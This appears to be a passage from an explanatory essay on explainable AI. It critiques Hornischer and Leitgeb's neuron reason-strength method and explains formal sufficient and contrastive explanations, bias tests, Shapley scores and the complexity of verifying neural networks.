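Leitgeb lectured on his theory in March 2025 at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Séminaire général de l'IHPST*. According to the announcement, the theory "might have some applications in explainable AI". Two months later, Hornischer and Leitgeb published a method that treats a neuron's activations as a list of strengths. For the lender's single neuron, it works as follows.

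1. Choose the worlds. Here they are the 16 possible applicants.
2. Run the network on each world and record the neuron's activation. For the lender this is the score, which ranges from −2.5 for the applicant with no points to 2.5 for the one with all four.
3. Choose a prior, usually one that makes all worlds equally likely, and revise it with this list. The probability of an applicant like Anna rises from 0.06 to 0.13, and that of the applicant with all four points rises to 0.34.
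4. For any claim of interest, compare the old and new odds.

| Claim | Old probability | New probability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant has a steady income | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| The applicant has low debt (likewise for no past default, and for district D) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| The lender approves | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

Income has twice the strength of the other features, just as it has twice their weight. But the lender calculates the score from the income, while the strength measures how far the score supports the claim that there is an income. Giordano and Theseider Dupré's defaults also run in this reverse direction, from "approved" to "has a steady income".

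The constant of 2.5 does not affect the four features' strengths, because it lowers every score equally and the rescaling removes it. A much stricter lender that subtracts 4.5, and so approves only the applicant with all four points, would have the same strengths for income, debt, defaults and address. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a purely logical reading, in which a neuron represents the set of worlds where its activation is positive. For the lender, this set is the proposition "the lender approves", and it does change with the constant.

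The theory suits networks because neurons add up weighted inputs. The input for steady income has its own list, with 1 in eight worlds and 0 in the other eight, so its strength as a reason for "steady income" is 0.5. The lender's weight of 2 doubles this to 1.0. In a larger network, each neuron's list is likewise a weighted sum of the lists in the previous layer, plus a constant, before the neuron applies its activation function. The method also handles neurons that take part in many patterns, since one list can support many claims, each with a different strength.

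### Digits and better reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained to over 99 percent accuracy. They used 1,024 images that the network had not seen in training, each with its correct label, as the worlds. They report, for example, a neuron with a strength of 2.36 for "the image shows a 3", which is enough to raise the probability of a 3 from 10 percent to about 93 percent. Strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones, and each of the ten output neurons strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others. In three copies of the network with different random starting points, the output neurons behaved alike, but the roles of individual hidden neurons varied.

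They then ran two tests for each digit, intervening on a hidden layer of 128 neurons to find out whether these strengths were related to the network's answers.

In the easier test, they showed the network images of a digit, say 7, and picked the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a 7. They replaced the activation *a* of each neuron with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average activation. The network then changed its answer every time for every digit except 1. In the harder test, they showed it images of other digits, picked the 20 neurons that most strongly supported a 7 and set each to *m* − 5*a*. They counted a success only if the network answered 7. The success rate was about 60 percent for all digits except 3, 4 and 9.

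They also checked whether images of the same digit produce similar activations across a whole layer. These images formed clear clusters in the hidden layer but not in the first layer. Hornischer and Leitgeb take this as evidence that the network's reasons match the structure of the world. However, the test uses the raw activations rather than the strengths, and any network that tells digits apart with 99 percent accuracy must separate them somewhere before the output.

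The method can also guide training. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a second LeNet with an extra penalty that grows when an output neuron gives only weak support to its own digit. Its accuracy was 99.12 percent, compared with 99.11 percent for a copy trained on the same data without the penalty. In the harder intervention test, the network trained with the penalty had success rates of 60 to 80 percent for all ten digits.

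Hornischer and Leitgeb also found that the new network was more robust to adversarial noise, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. At a noise level of 0.15, the network with the penalty classified 78.6 percent of the images correctly, and its copy 69.9 percent. At 0.25, the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 percent.

An experiment in the appendix counts against the idea that better reasons make a network more robust. Hornischer and Leitgeb used a different penalty, which pushes each output neuron towards an ideal reason for its digit, one that has the value 1 in every world where the digit is right and −1 in all others. This raised the success rate in the harder test to well above 90 percent for every digit except 2. The network therefore had better reasons by their measure, but it was no more robust against noise than its copy.

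The first penalty may simply have made the network's outputs more extreme. This kind of attack follows the slope of the network's error, and extreme outputs can flatten that slope without otherwise improving the network. Hornischer and Leitgeb tried only one kind of attack and suggest testing others.

### Fair reasons for predicting income

In the next experiment, networks predicted whether a person earns more than a threshold, for which Hornischer and Leitgeb used 25,000 and 50,000 dollars. The data covered 22,268 people in Alabama in 2018, with ten facts about each, including age, occupation, education, race and sex. Sex was the protected feature. Hornischer and Leitgeb calculated how strongly the output neuron supports the network's own positive predictions, once among men and once among women. During training they penalised the squared difference between these two strengths, and they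 repeated the comparison 100 times.

With the lower threshold, the penalty reduced the difference in strength without making the predictions worse, but it did not improve either of the two standard measures of fairness. Disparate impact compares how often each group receives a positive prediction, and equality of opportunity compares this only among people who actually earn more than the threshold. With the higher threshold, disparate impact improved, but the difference in strength was already perfect without the penalty, so it is unclear whether better reasons contributed to the improvement.

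The new measure also misses an obvious kind of unfairness. Suppose a lender gives every successful applicant a score of 1 and every unsuccessful one a score of −1. Approval then multiplies the odds by e² in any group, so its strength is exactly 1 for both men and women, even if the lender approves 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. Hornischer and Leitgeb present their measure as an addition to the standard ones, and it cannot replace them.

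### Film reviews in a language model

The last experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each of its 24 layers passes on a list of 896 numbers for every piece of text, and Hornischer and Leitgeb treated each position in this list as a neuron. The worlds were 1,024 prompts, each asking about the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. They used a standard sentiment-scoring program to pick out the 25 most positive and 25 most negative sentences. The claims "positive" and "negative" were the two sets of prompts containing these sentences.

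Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the result on 500 other sentences. They asked the model to answer "a" for positive or "b" for negative, and it was right 91.2 percent of the time. They then changed ten neurons in the last layer. When the model had correctly answered "positive", they set the five neurons that most strongly supported positivity to *m* − 5*a*, and the five that counted most against it to their averages. This changed the answer to "negative" in 97.9 percent of cases. When the model had correctly answered "negative", they did the same with the neurons for negativity, using *m* − 7*a*, and the answer changed to "positive" in 98.6 percent of cases.

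The first set of prompts asked for the words "positive" and "negative", while the second asked for letters, so the five neurons were not tied to one form of answer, which counts in the method's favour. Their effect on the model's probabilities was uneven, though. Pushing towards "negative" lowered the average probability of "a" from 67.2 to 27.8 percent, while pushing towards "positive" lowered that of "b" from 69.1 to 2.4 percent.

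They also asked the model what it thought of the film *Titanic*. It called watching the film "one of cinema's greatest achievements" after a push towards positivity, but after a push towards negativity it rambled about "varying interpretations and general sentiments" and gave no clear opinion in the passage they quote. Across 100 answers in each condition, the sentiment program did find the expected shifts.

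### Support without influence

Suppose that every applicant with a steady income has a company pension, that no other applicant does, and that the lender never asks about pensions. "Has a pension" is then true in the same worlds as "has a steady income", so it also gets a strength of 1.0. If propositions are sets of worlds, the two claims are the same proposition, and no calculation with these worlds can distinguish them.

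Even an imperfect correlation can make the strength higher for a property the lender doesn't use than for one it does. If 90 percent of the applicants with a steady income have a pension, and 10 percent of the others do, the strength for "has a pension" is about 0.71. The strength for low debt is only 0.5, although the lender uses debt and has no information about pensions. A strength therefore measures what a neuron's activation is evidence for, not what the network uses. The measure could still help someone looking for indirect discrimination, because a score that strongly supports "the applicant is a man" carries information about sex even if sex was never entered as an input. It would not show that sex was among the lender's reasons.

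Interventions solve part of this problem. A hidden neuron that copied the applicant's income but had no connection to the output would still have a fairly high strength for "steady income". An intervention would show that the neuron plays no part in the decision, because changing its activation would have no effect. The tests on LeNet and Qwen suggest that the chosen neurons, as groups, did affect the output.

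But intervening on a neuron cannot show which of two correlated claims we should read it as. If a neuron tracks both income and pensions, changing it has the same effect on the decision whichever label we choose. We would need applicants who have an income but no pension, and the chosen worlds contain none. The experiment with film reviews has the same gap. Highly positive reviews also contain many words like "wonderful", and the five neurons might respond to those words rather than to the reviewer's opinion. Sarcastic reviews would help to separate the two.

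The interventions were also drastic. The formula *m* − 5*a* moves a neuron with an average *m* of 1 and a current activation *a* of −2 to 11. Hornischer and Leitgeb set five neurons to 20 times their averages to push the *Titanic* answers towards negativity, compared with twice the average to push them towards positivity. They do not explain how they chose these multipliers.

In the harder digit test, the divergence between the network's probabilities before and after the intervention was around 30 on a logarithmic scale. If the network first gave its original answer a probability close to 1, that probability fell to less than one in a trillion. The intervention may have broken the network rather than outweighed the reasons for its original answer.

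The usual control is to apply the same changes to randomly chosen neurons, but neither the paper nor its appendices describe one. This matters most for the easier digit test, where any wrong answer counts as a success. The sentiment test is also vulnerable because it has only two answers, so damage that flips the model's answer looks the same as a change of sentiment. The harder digit test is the best evidence for the method. Random damage might well push a network towards one particular digit, but it would be unlikely to produce the requested digit 60 percent of the time when the request varies among several digits.

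### Units of strength

If we double all the lender's weights and its constant, every score doubles and every decision stays the same, but the strength for "steady income" rises from 1.0 to 2.0. A similar change is possible in any network that uses the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the neuron's strengths change but the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

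Leitgeb's theory lets the unit of strength be chosen freely, but Hornischer and Leitgeb use one unit for all neurons. That choice is hard to justify as a basis for comparing strengths across neurons or layers. They find greater strengths in later layers, but this may partly reflect larger numbers in those layers.

A neuron's strength also differs from Good's weight of evidence because of the problem of units. If a neuron has an activation of 0.01 for every image of a 3 and 0 for every other image, an activation of 0.01 makes it certain that the image shows a 3, so the weight of evidence is infinite. The method gives this neuron a strength of 0.005 because it treats each activation as if it were already a logarithm of probability. That is plausible for an output neuron that has learned to express log odds, but much less plausible for a neuron in the middle of the network.

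Large activations cause the opposite problem. If one of 1,024 worlds has an activation 10 points higher than any other, revision multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so it outweighs all the others combined. The neuron's strength for "the image shows a 3" then depends mostly on whether that one image shows a 3.

### Adding neurons together

Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up the neurons' lists. They defend this by claiming that revising beliefs by the sum gives the same result as a convex combination, or weighted average, of the separate revisions. A small example disproves this. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two neurons, and each neuron has the list (1, 0). Each neuron on its own raises the probability of the first world to 0.73, so any weighted average of the two results is also 0.73. Revising by the sum, (2, 0), raises the probability to 0.88.

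Revising by one list and then by the other does have the same effect as revising once by their sum. This result supports adding lists as long as the neurons are separate reasons, but neurons in the same layer often aren't. If ten hidden neurons all copied the lender's income input, they would together have a strength of 5 for "steady income" and would raise its probability from 0.5 to over 0.9999, although ten copies of an entry in a file are no better evidence than one. Leitgeb's later restriction to reasons that do not overlap would rule out this sum, but applying it requires first working out which neurons overlap.

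Plain addition also ignores how the network combines the neurons. If we add up the lists of the lender's four inputs, all four features get a strength of 0.5, even though the lender counts income double. In LeNet, Hornischer and Leitgeb added up whole layers and noticed that the input layer already makes some images more probable than others, and that later layers amplify this bias. The input neurons hold the brightness of the pixels, so their sum mostly measures how much ink is in the image. That amount naturally varies between images, and it is not what makes LeNet recognise a 7.

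These faults arise in applying the theory to networks and do not affect Leitgeb's axioms. They seem repairable, for instance by weighting neurons as the next layer does and adding random controls, but there is little sign of a repaired version so far. Leitgeb's *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications* of June 2026 lists the article on the theory and a simplified sequel, both forthcoming in philosophy journals, but does not include the paper with Hornischer among his articles or chapters. No other group appears to have published a replication.

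Even a repaired version would describe the lender in general rather than a single decision, because its strengths for income, debt and address are the same for Anna and Ben. Ben's address has only half the strength of his income, but he needed both to get the loan. Anna would still have got hers if she had moved out of district D.

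## Which facts about a case guarantee the network's decision?

Ben's steady income and his address in district D together guarantee his loan, regardless of his debts and defaults, but neither fact is enough alone. Such a group of facts is called a sufficient set. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation, a prime implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022) confirm in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that these names mean the same thing.

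Suppose a network f gives the input v the decision c. A set S of features is sufficient for this decision if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c,

and no smaller set inside S has this property. In the language of possible worlds, the decision follows from the facts in S, given the network's rule. This is classical consequence, so learning more about the applicant can never cancel the conclusion, as "penguin" cancelled "flies".

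A contrastive set shows what would have had to be different for the network to decide otherwise. A set C of features is contrastive if some possible input differs from v only on features in C and gets another decision, and no smaller set inside C has this property. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, treat sufficient sets as answers to "Why did I get the loan?" and contrastive sets as answers to "Why didn't I get it?"

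| Applicant | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | {income, low debt} and {income, district D} | {income} and {low debt, district D} |
| Ben | {income, district D} | {income} and {district D} |

Anna would lose her loan if she lost her income, because her score would fall from 1.5 to −0.5. She would keep it, with a score of 0.5, if she lost either her low debt or her address, but not if she lost both. None of the sets of facts that guarantee her loan includes her past default.

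The idea comes from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They took classifiers that compare a calculated probability with a threshold, turned each one into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same decisions, and computed the explanations from the diagram. In their example, a university considers work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether the student is applying for the first time. For a student with all four points in her favour, work experience and good grades are sufficient. If we go through the 16 possible applicants, we find two more sufficient sets for her. Each combines a first application and a passed exam with either good grades or work experience. A sufficient set therefore needn't have the fewest facts possible, as long as we can't drop any of its facts without losing the guarantee.

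Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) removed the need for a diagram in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their method works for any model that can be written as constraints for an automatic solver, and they applied it to neural networks. They call the explanations "abductive" because abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the decision, and the hypotheses are facts about the input.

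These sets depend only on which inputs get which decisions. The lender with the 16-row table has the same sets as the lender with weights, so a sufficient set guarantees the decision without describing how the lender computes it. A sufficient set also doesn't show that the decision is sensible. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves credit for a 30-year-old with a job, a good loan history and an income of 5,000. The job and the loan history are sufficient, so the network would approve the same applicant on the lowest income it accepts as input.

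### Freeing one fact at a time

The basic algorithm starts with all the facts about a case and tries to do without each in turn:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Pick a feature and free it, so that it can take any possible value.
3. Ask a solver whether the decision can now change.
4. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it. If it can't, leave it free.
5. Go on to the next feature, until each has had its turn.

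For Anna, we can do the solver's calculation by hand. The lender approves everyone with a score above 0, so we only need to find the lowest score that the free features allow.

| Feature to free | Facts still fixed | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Low debt, past default, district D | −0.5 | Keep income |
| Debt | Income, past default, district D | 0.5 | Leave debt free |
| Past default | Income, district D | 0.5 | Leave past default free |
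| District | Income | −0.5 | Keep district D |

The result is {income, district D}. If we free the district before the debt, we get {income, low debt} instead. The order in which we free features determines which sufficient set we get, and each run finds only one. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that freeing the less important features first can lead to smaller sets.

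One pass over the features is enough, because a feature that we had to keep never becomes unnecessary later. If freeing it allows some input with a different decision, that input is still allowed after we free other features.

Adding up weights is no longer enough to find the lowest score when a network has several layers. Queiroz and colleagues describe how Ignatiev's method encodes a network with the activation function ReLU. For each hidden neuron, the solver gets two non-negative unknowns, x and s. Their difference x − s must equal the neuron's weighted sum plus its constant, and a yes-or-no variable forces one of the two to be zero. As in the network, x therefore equals this total when it is positive and is zero otherwise. The analyst then adds the facts that are still fixed and the claim that a different decision wins. If these constraints have no solution, the fixed facts guarantee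 the decision. Otherwise, the solver returns a solution as a counterexample, which an outsider can check by running the network on that input.

### How the two families fit together

Every sufficient set shares at least one fact with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set S and a contrastive set C had no facts in common, some change to the features in C alone would alter the decision while leaving every fact in S in place. This is impossible, because the facts in S guarantee the decision.

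A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if we can't drop any of its members. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the sufficient sets of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive sets, and vice versa. Their proof relies on Raymond Reiter's result from the 1980s about diagnosing faults. Anna's contrastive sets are {income} and {low debt, district D}. To hit both, we need her income and one of the other two facts, so her sufficient sets are {income, low debt} and {income, district D}. The minimal hitting sets of these two are her contrastive sets, {income} and {low debt, district D}.

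If changing a single feature can alter the decision, that feature belongs to every sufficient set, so the algorithm can keep it without further checks. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive sets first is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient set. For yes-or-no features, changing one necessary fact always reverses the decision, but changing two may not. Its example is a rule that gives a yes decision if Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. When all three are true, each is necessary, yet the decision stays yes if X and Y both become false.

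They also combine all the sufficient sets into one formula, the complete reason for the decision. Anna's is "a steady income, and either low debt or an address in district D", and Ben's is "a steady income and an address in district D". These formulas show how the two cases differ, even though Hornischer and Leitgeb's method gave both applicants identical strengths.

### A test for bias

Suppose an anti-discrimination rule makes the district a protected feature. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) defines a decision as biased if changing only protected features would have altered it, and a classifier as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth's test for this uses the sufficient sets:

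| Sufficient sets with a protected feature | The decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | Biased | Biased |
| Some | Not biased | Biased |
| None | Not biased | May or may not be biased |

Ben's approval is biased because his only sufficient set contains the district. Anna's approval is not biased, because {income, low debt} would have secured her loan wherever she lived. But her other sufficient set contains the district, which shows that the lender is biased.

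The hitting sets explain why the test works for single decisions. If every sufficient set contains a protected feature, the protected features hit all the sufficient sets, so they include a contrastive set, and changing them can alter the decision. Proving that a lender is biased from one fair decision takes a different argument. No smaller part of {income, district D} is sufficient, so income alone is not sufficient, and the lender must reject some applicant with a steady income, namely the one with no other points. If that applicant moved to district D, the lender would approve the loan. An auditor can therefore use Anna's file and the lender's rule to prove that the lender is biased, without seeing a biased decision.

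*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* treats coming from a rich hometown as the protected feature in a university admissions example. One applicant's decision has five sufficient sets, and three of them contain this feature, so the classifier is biased but the decision isn't. The decision for a second applicant, Scott, has four sufficient sets, and it is biased because all of them contain the feature.

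The test covers only the features someone has marked as protected. If the rule protected ethnicity and the lender used the district as a substitute for it, every decision would still pass the test.

### Which inputs are possible?

The definitions refer to every possible input, so anyone applying them must specify which inputs are possible. Queiroz and colleagues give each feature a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.5 and 2.1 metres for a person's height. These limits still allow combinations that never occur, such as a young child with a mortgage, and a sufficient set must guarantee the network's decision for those too.

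Suppose that a steady income always comes with low debt or no past default. Every applicant with a steady income then scores at least 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so {income} alone is sufficient for Anna. It is also her only contrastive set. She can no longer lose both her low debt and her address, because anyone with a steady income and a past default must have low debt.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) credits Yu and colleagues with introducing explanations of this kind, which restrict the values that the free features can take. Their advantage is that they leave out facts needed only to rule out impossible cases. But if a restriction is false, the guarantee is false too. Ben has a steady income, high debt and a past default, so he is a counterexample to the assumption about income. If that assumption is true only of most people,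 then "income, therefore approval" is a default rule in the sense of Leitgeb's nets, and Ben's file without the address is an exception to it, as penguins are to the rule that birds fly.

The restriction also affects the bias test. The district no longer appears in any of Anna's sets, so we can no longer tell from her file that the lender is biased. The lender is still biased, because an applicant with low debt, no past default and no steady income gets a loan only in district D. The problem is worse if the form also asks for a postcode and we exclude every input in which postcode and district disagree. Then nobody can change the district alone, so if only the district is protected, no decision counts as biased. An auditor therefore has to examine the list of possible inputs as carefully as the network.

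### Small changes to an image

When the input is an image, a sufficient set may have to include many of its pixels. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if a solver can set the pixels outside the set to any brightness, it may be able to draw a different digit in them.

Researchers therefore often consider only small changes. They choose a distance ε and call a set of pixels sufficient if the decision stays the same for every image within ε of the original that keeps those pixels unchanged. Under one common distance measure, each of the other pixels can change by at most ε. Checking whether a set is sufficient then means checking whether adversarial noise of that size can change the decision without altering the pixels in the set.

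The guarantee doesn't cover images further away, including most other people's handwriting. Which pixels are sufficient also depends on ε. If ε is so small that no permitted change alters the decision, the empty set is sufficient, and the explanation includes no pixels. A larger ε requires more of them. A list of "the pixels responsible for the 7" therefore has no definite meaning unless ε is stated.

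### Sufficient in most cases

Explanations can also be made shorter by accepting some exceptions. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets of facts that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. It also considers the contrastive counterpart, features that, when changed, alter the decision with more than a given probability, and proves a first duality result between the two.

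The lender approves 7 of the 8 applicants with a steady income. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, a steady income therefore gives an 87.5 percent chance of approval, so {income} is enough to explain Anna's loan at a threshold of 80 percent. It is also enough to explain Ben's, but his decision is biased and this shorter explanation omits the district. A bias test that relied on these sets would miss the bias.

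Adding a fact can also make a set less sufficient. Among applicants with low debt and an address in district D, 75 percent get a loan. Adding Anna's past default lowers the figure to 50 percent, since only those with an income still qualify. The single pass through the features worked because adding facts could never weaken a guarantee. When adding facts can lower the percentage, the pass may stop at a set that still contains a superfluous fact.

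The percentages also depend on the choice of probabilities. Real applicants are not spread evenly over 16 types, so the lender might approve far fewer than 87.5 percent of those with a steady income.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of listing sets of facts that guarantee the decision. SHAP, one of the most widely used, relies on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. The calculation starts from the network's average output. It then adds the facts of the case one by one and records how much each changes the expected output. A feature's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders of the facts.

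The second column below gives the scores for Anna's facts if an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0 and all 16 applicants are equally likely. The third column gives the scores from a variant that divides up sufficiency instead.

| Fact about Anna | Shapley score | Shapley score for sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Low debt | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| District D | 0.08 | 0.17 |
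| Past default | −0.08 | 0 |

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) explains that a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient set or, equivalently, in at least one contrastive set. Anna's past default is irrelevant in this sense, yet its score is equal in size and opposite in sign to that of her low debt. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that Shapley scores can even rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Soria and colleagues cite Marques-Silva and Huang's 2024 work as a reason to distrust some scoring methods.

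A simplified version of Lucie's credit score shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone who has ever paid late gets 550. For everyone else, the score depends on whether they own a car and whether they have a second credit card.

| No late payments | Second card | No second card |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 500 | 800 |
| No car | 600 | 300 |

Lucie has paid late, owns a car and has a second card, and she gets 550. Her late payments alone guarantee that number, whether or not she has the car or the card. But if all combinations are equally likely, the late payments have a Shapley score of exactly 0, the car has 12.5 and the card has −12.5.

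Shapley scores explain why an output differs from the average. Lucie's output of 550 equals the average, so her three scores correctly add up to zero. But she wants to know why she got 550. If the bank sent her those three numbers, she would look for the cause in her car and her card.

They can also object, correctly, that the example is contrived. In 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive sets and SHAP's explanations, so such extreme disagreement may be rare. But a correlation across many cases gives little assurance to a person disputing a single decision.

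A better reply is to keep the Shapley calculation but give each set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Relevant features then always score above 0, and irrelevant features always score 0, because adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Lucie's late payments score 1 and everything else scores 0.

However, the variant leaves out that Anna's past default counted against her, even though her other facts outweighed it. The original score of −0.08 shows this, and a negative reason strength would too, but no sufficient set does. "Irrelevant" here means only that a fact plays no part in guaranteeing the outcome. To describe how the lender weighed Anna's case, we also need the facts that counted against her.

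### Regions, prototypes and confidence

So far, each fact in a sufficient set has been an exact value. For a number such as income or age, few other applicants will match that value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with sets of values, such as a range of ages, and shows that the duality with contrastive sets still holds.

Kolárik and colleagues go further and allow any condition on the inputs that guarantees the decision. Their example is a small network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

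h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

The network chooses class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂. It does so for the input (1, 1, 3), where h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0. There are several ways to explain this decision, each more general than the one before:

| Type of explanation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 |
| Intervals | x₁ is between 1 and 4, and x₃ is between 3 and 4 |
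| Region | x₁ + x₃ is at least 4 |

The last condition works because x₂ can't exceed 4, so h₂ must be 0. Unlike the other two explanations, it shows that the inputs can compensate for each other. Kolárik and colleagues find such regions using the solver's proof that the original input cannot get a different decision. A technique called Craig interpolation extracts from this proof a more general condition that still rules out any other decision. They applied it to a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 facts about a patient, and obtained regions that relate features such as age and blood pressure. They admit that more general conditions are often harder to read.

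For images, Soria and colleagues use prototypes instead of pixels. Prototypes are typical parts of training images that the network has learned to detect. The network scores how strongly each prototype appears in an image, then adds up the weighted scores for each class. The usual explanation of such a network's decision shows the highest-scoring prototypes.

In an example with two species of penguin, the network detects a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8, an emperor penguin's neck patch with a score of 3, and little else. It chooses royal by 115 points to 47, and the explanation is the beak. A second picture can have the same beak score, still the highest, but much stronger signs of an emperor penguin. The network then chooses emperor by 137 points to 115, although the same explanation applies. Soria and colleagues therefore require the prototypes listed in an explanation to guarantee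 the class.

In this example, adding the neck patch to the list is enough. Every other prototype then scores at most 3, and if scores can't be negative, royal wins by at least 95 to 81. Conditions on beaks and neck patches are easier to understand than conditions on pixels, as long as the names are right. Soria and colleagues point out that the names in their example are only for the reader, since training neither uses nor produces them.

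A set of features can guarantee a decision even if the decision could still be close. The logistic function converts Anna's score of 1.5 to a confidence of 0.82, but her sufficient set {income, low debt} guarantees only a score of 0.5, or a confidence of 0.62. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, calculate this minimum confidence and let the user require a higher one. The algorithm stays the same, except that it frees a feature only if the confidence can't fall below the chosen level.

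They tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On a standard census dataset with 14 facts per person, the model's average confidence for people in the positive class was 0.87, but ordinary sufficient sets guaranteed an average confidence of only 0.58. The strictest setting raised the guaranteed confidence to 0.84 and increased the average set size from 4.9 facts to 6.7.

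For one person, the model's confidence was 0.98. An ordinary sufficient set of five facts guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51, while a different set of six facts guaranteed 0.89. The larger set left out age and occupation but added marital status, so anyone using such sets to look for bias should check more than one level of confidence. Chagas and colleagues expect their approach to work for other models that report a confidence. For a neural network, the solver would have to find the lowest confidence possible as the features outside the set vary, not just check whether the decision can change.

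## How large a network can be analysed exactly?

To find a sufficient set for Lucie, the bank would have to write the network as a formula and then query a solver about each fact in her file. Writing the formula is easy, but solving it can take too long to be practical.

### A network as a formula

Let *a* be a ReLU unit's weighted sum plus its constant, and *y* its output, which is *a* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we know that *a* always lies between a negative lower bound *l* and a positive upper bound *u*. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe the unit with four linear constraints and a variable *z* that must be 0 or 1:

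- y ≥ a
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ uz

If z is 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ a, so y equals a. If z is 0, the fourth constraint forces y to be 0, which the first constraint allows only if a is not positive.

With every z fixed, the network is linear, and solvers handle linear constraints quickly. But each unit doubles the number of ways to fix the z values, so n units give 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and over 10¹⁵ for 50. SmartCredit, with ten layers of 128 neurons, would have about 10³⁸⁵ cases if its neurons were ReLU units. Many of these cases are impossible, and a good solver rules out large groups of them at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

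A small network from Gomes and colleagues has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

o₁ = h₁ + h₂ and o₂ = h₁ − h₂

The network predicts the class with the larger output. Two units could require four cases, but x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so only h₂ needs a case split.

Binarised networks don't need this arithmetic. Their weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so a neuron only counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights. Engineers can build this count from "and", "or" and "not" gates and give the resulting Boolean circuit to a solver for propositional logic. The toy lender isn't binarised, but its inputs are yes-or-no facts, so its rule can also be written as a Boolean formula.

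A third translation keeps the network's numbers by using Łukasiewicz logic, in which a claim can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not A" has the value 1 minus that of A, and one form of "or" adds two values and caps the sum at 1. Together, these operations can define a subtraction with the value max(0, A − B), which is what h₂ computes from x₁ and x₂. Preto and Finger summarise, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, a method for translating any ReLU network into this logic if its weights are rational and its outputs are cut off at 0 and 1.

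The logic can also express claims about all inputs. For a lending network, one such claim is that no small change to an applicant's file can lower the output from 0.9 or more to below 0.5. However, the translation first lists every region of inputs on which the network is linear, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Preto and Finger hope to replace this step with a direct translation.

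### How hard the questions are

If the bank claims that Lucie's late payments guarantee her score, a single file with the same late payments and a different score refutes the claim. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this counterexample by running the network on it once. Problems whose solutions are this easy to check form the class NP. Finding such a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP.

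Checking that a set is sufficient means showing that no counterexample exists, and this problem is coNP-complete. Computer scientists widely believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof. An outsider may therefore have no quick way to confirm a true guarantee, even though a single counterexample would quickly refute a false one.

| Question about a decision | Complexity |
|---|---|
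| Is there a counterexample to this set? | NP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k facts? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do some k facts preserve the decision with at least a given probability? | NP^PP-complete |

Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved the third result for ReLU networks in 2020. The solver has to find a set that works for every input, so it must answer a new coNP question for each candidate set. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved the fourth result for Boolean circuits in 2021. In that problem, the solver must count the inputs that leave the decision unchanged, whereas one counterexample is enough to refute sufficiency in an ordinary check.

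These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier, as the toy lender is.

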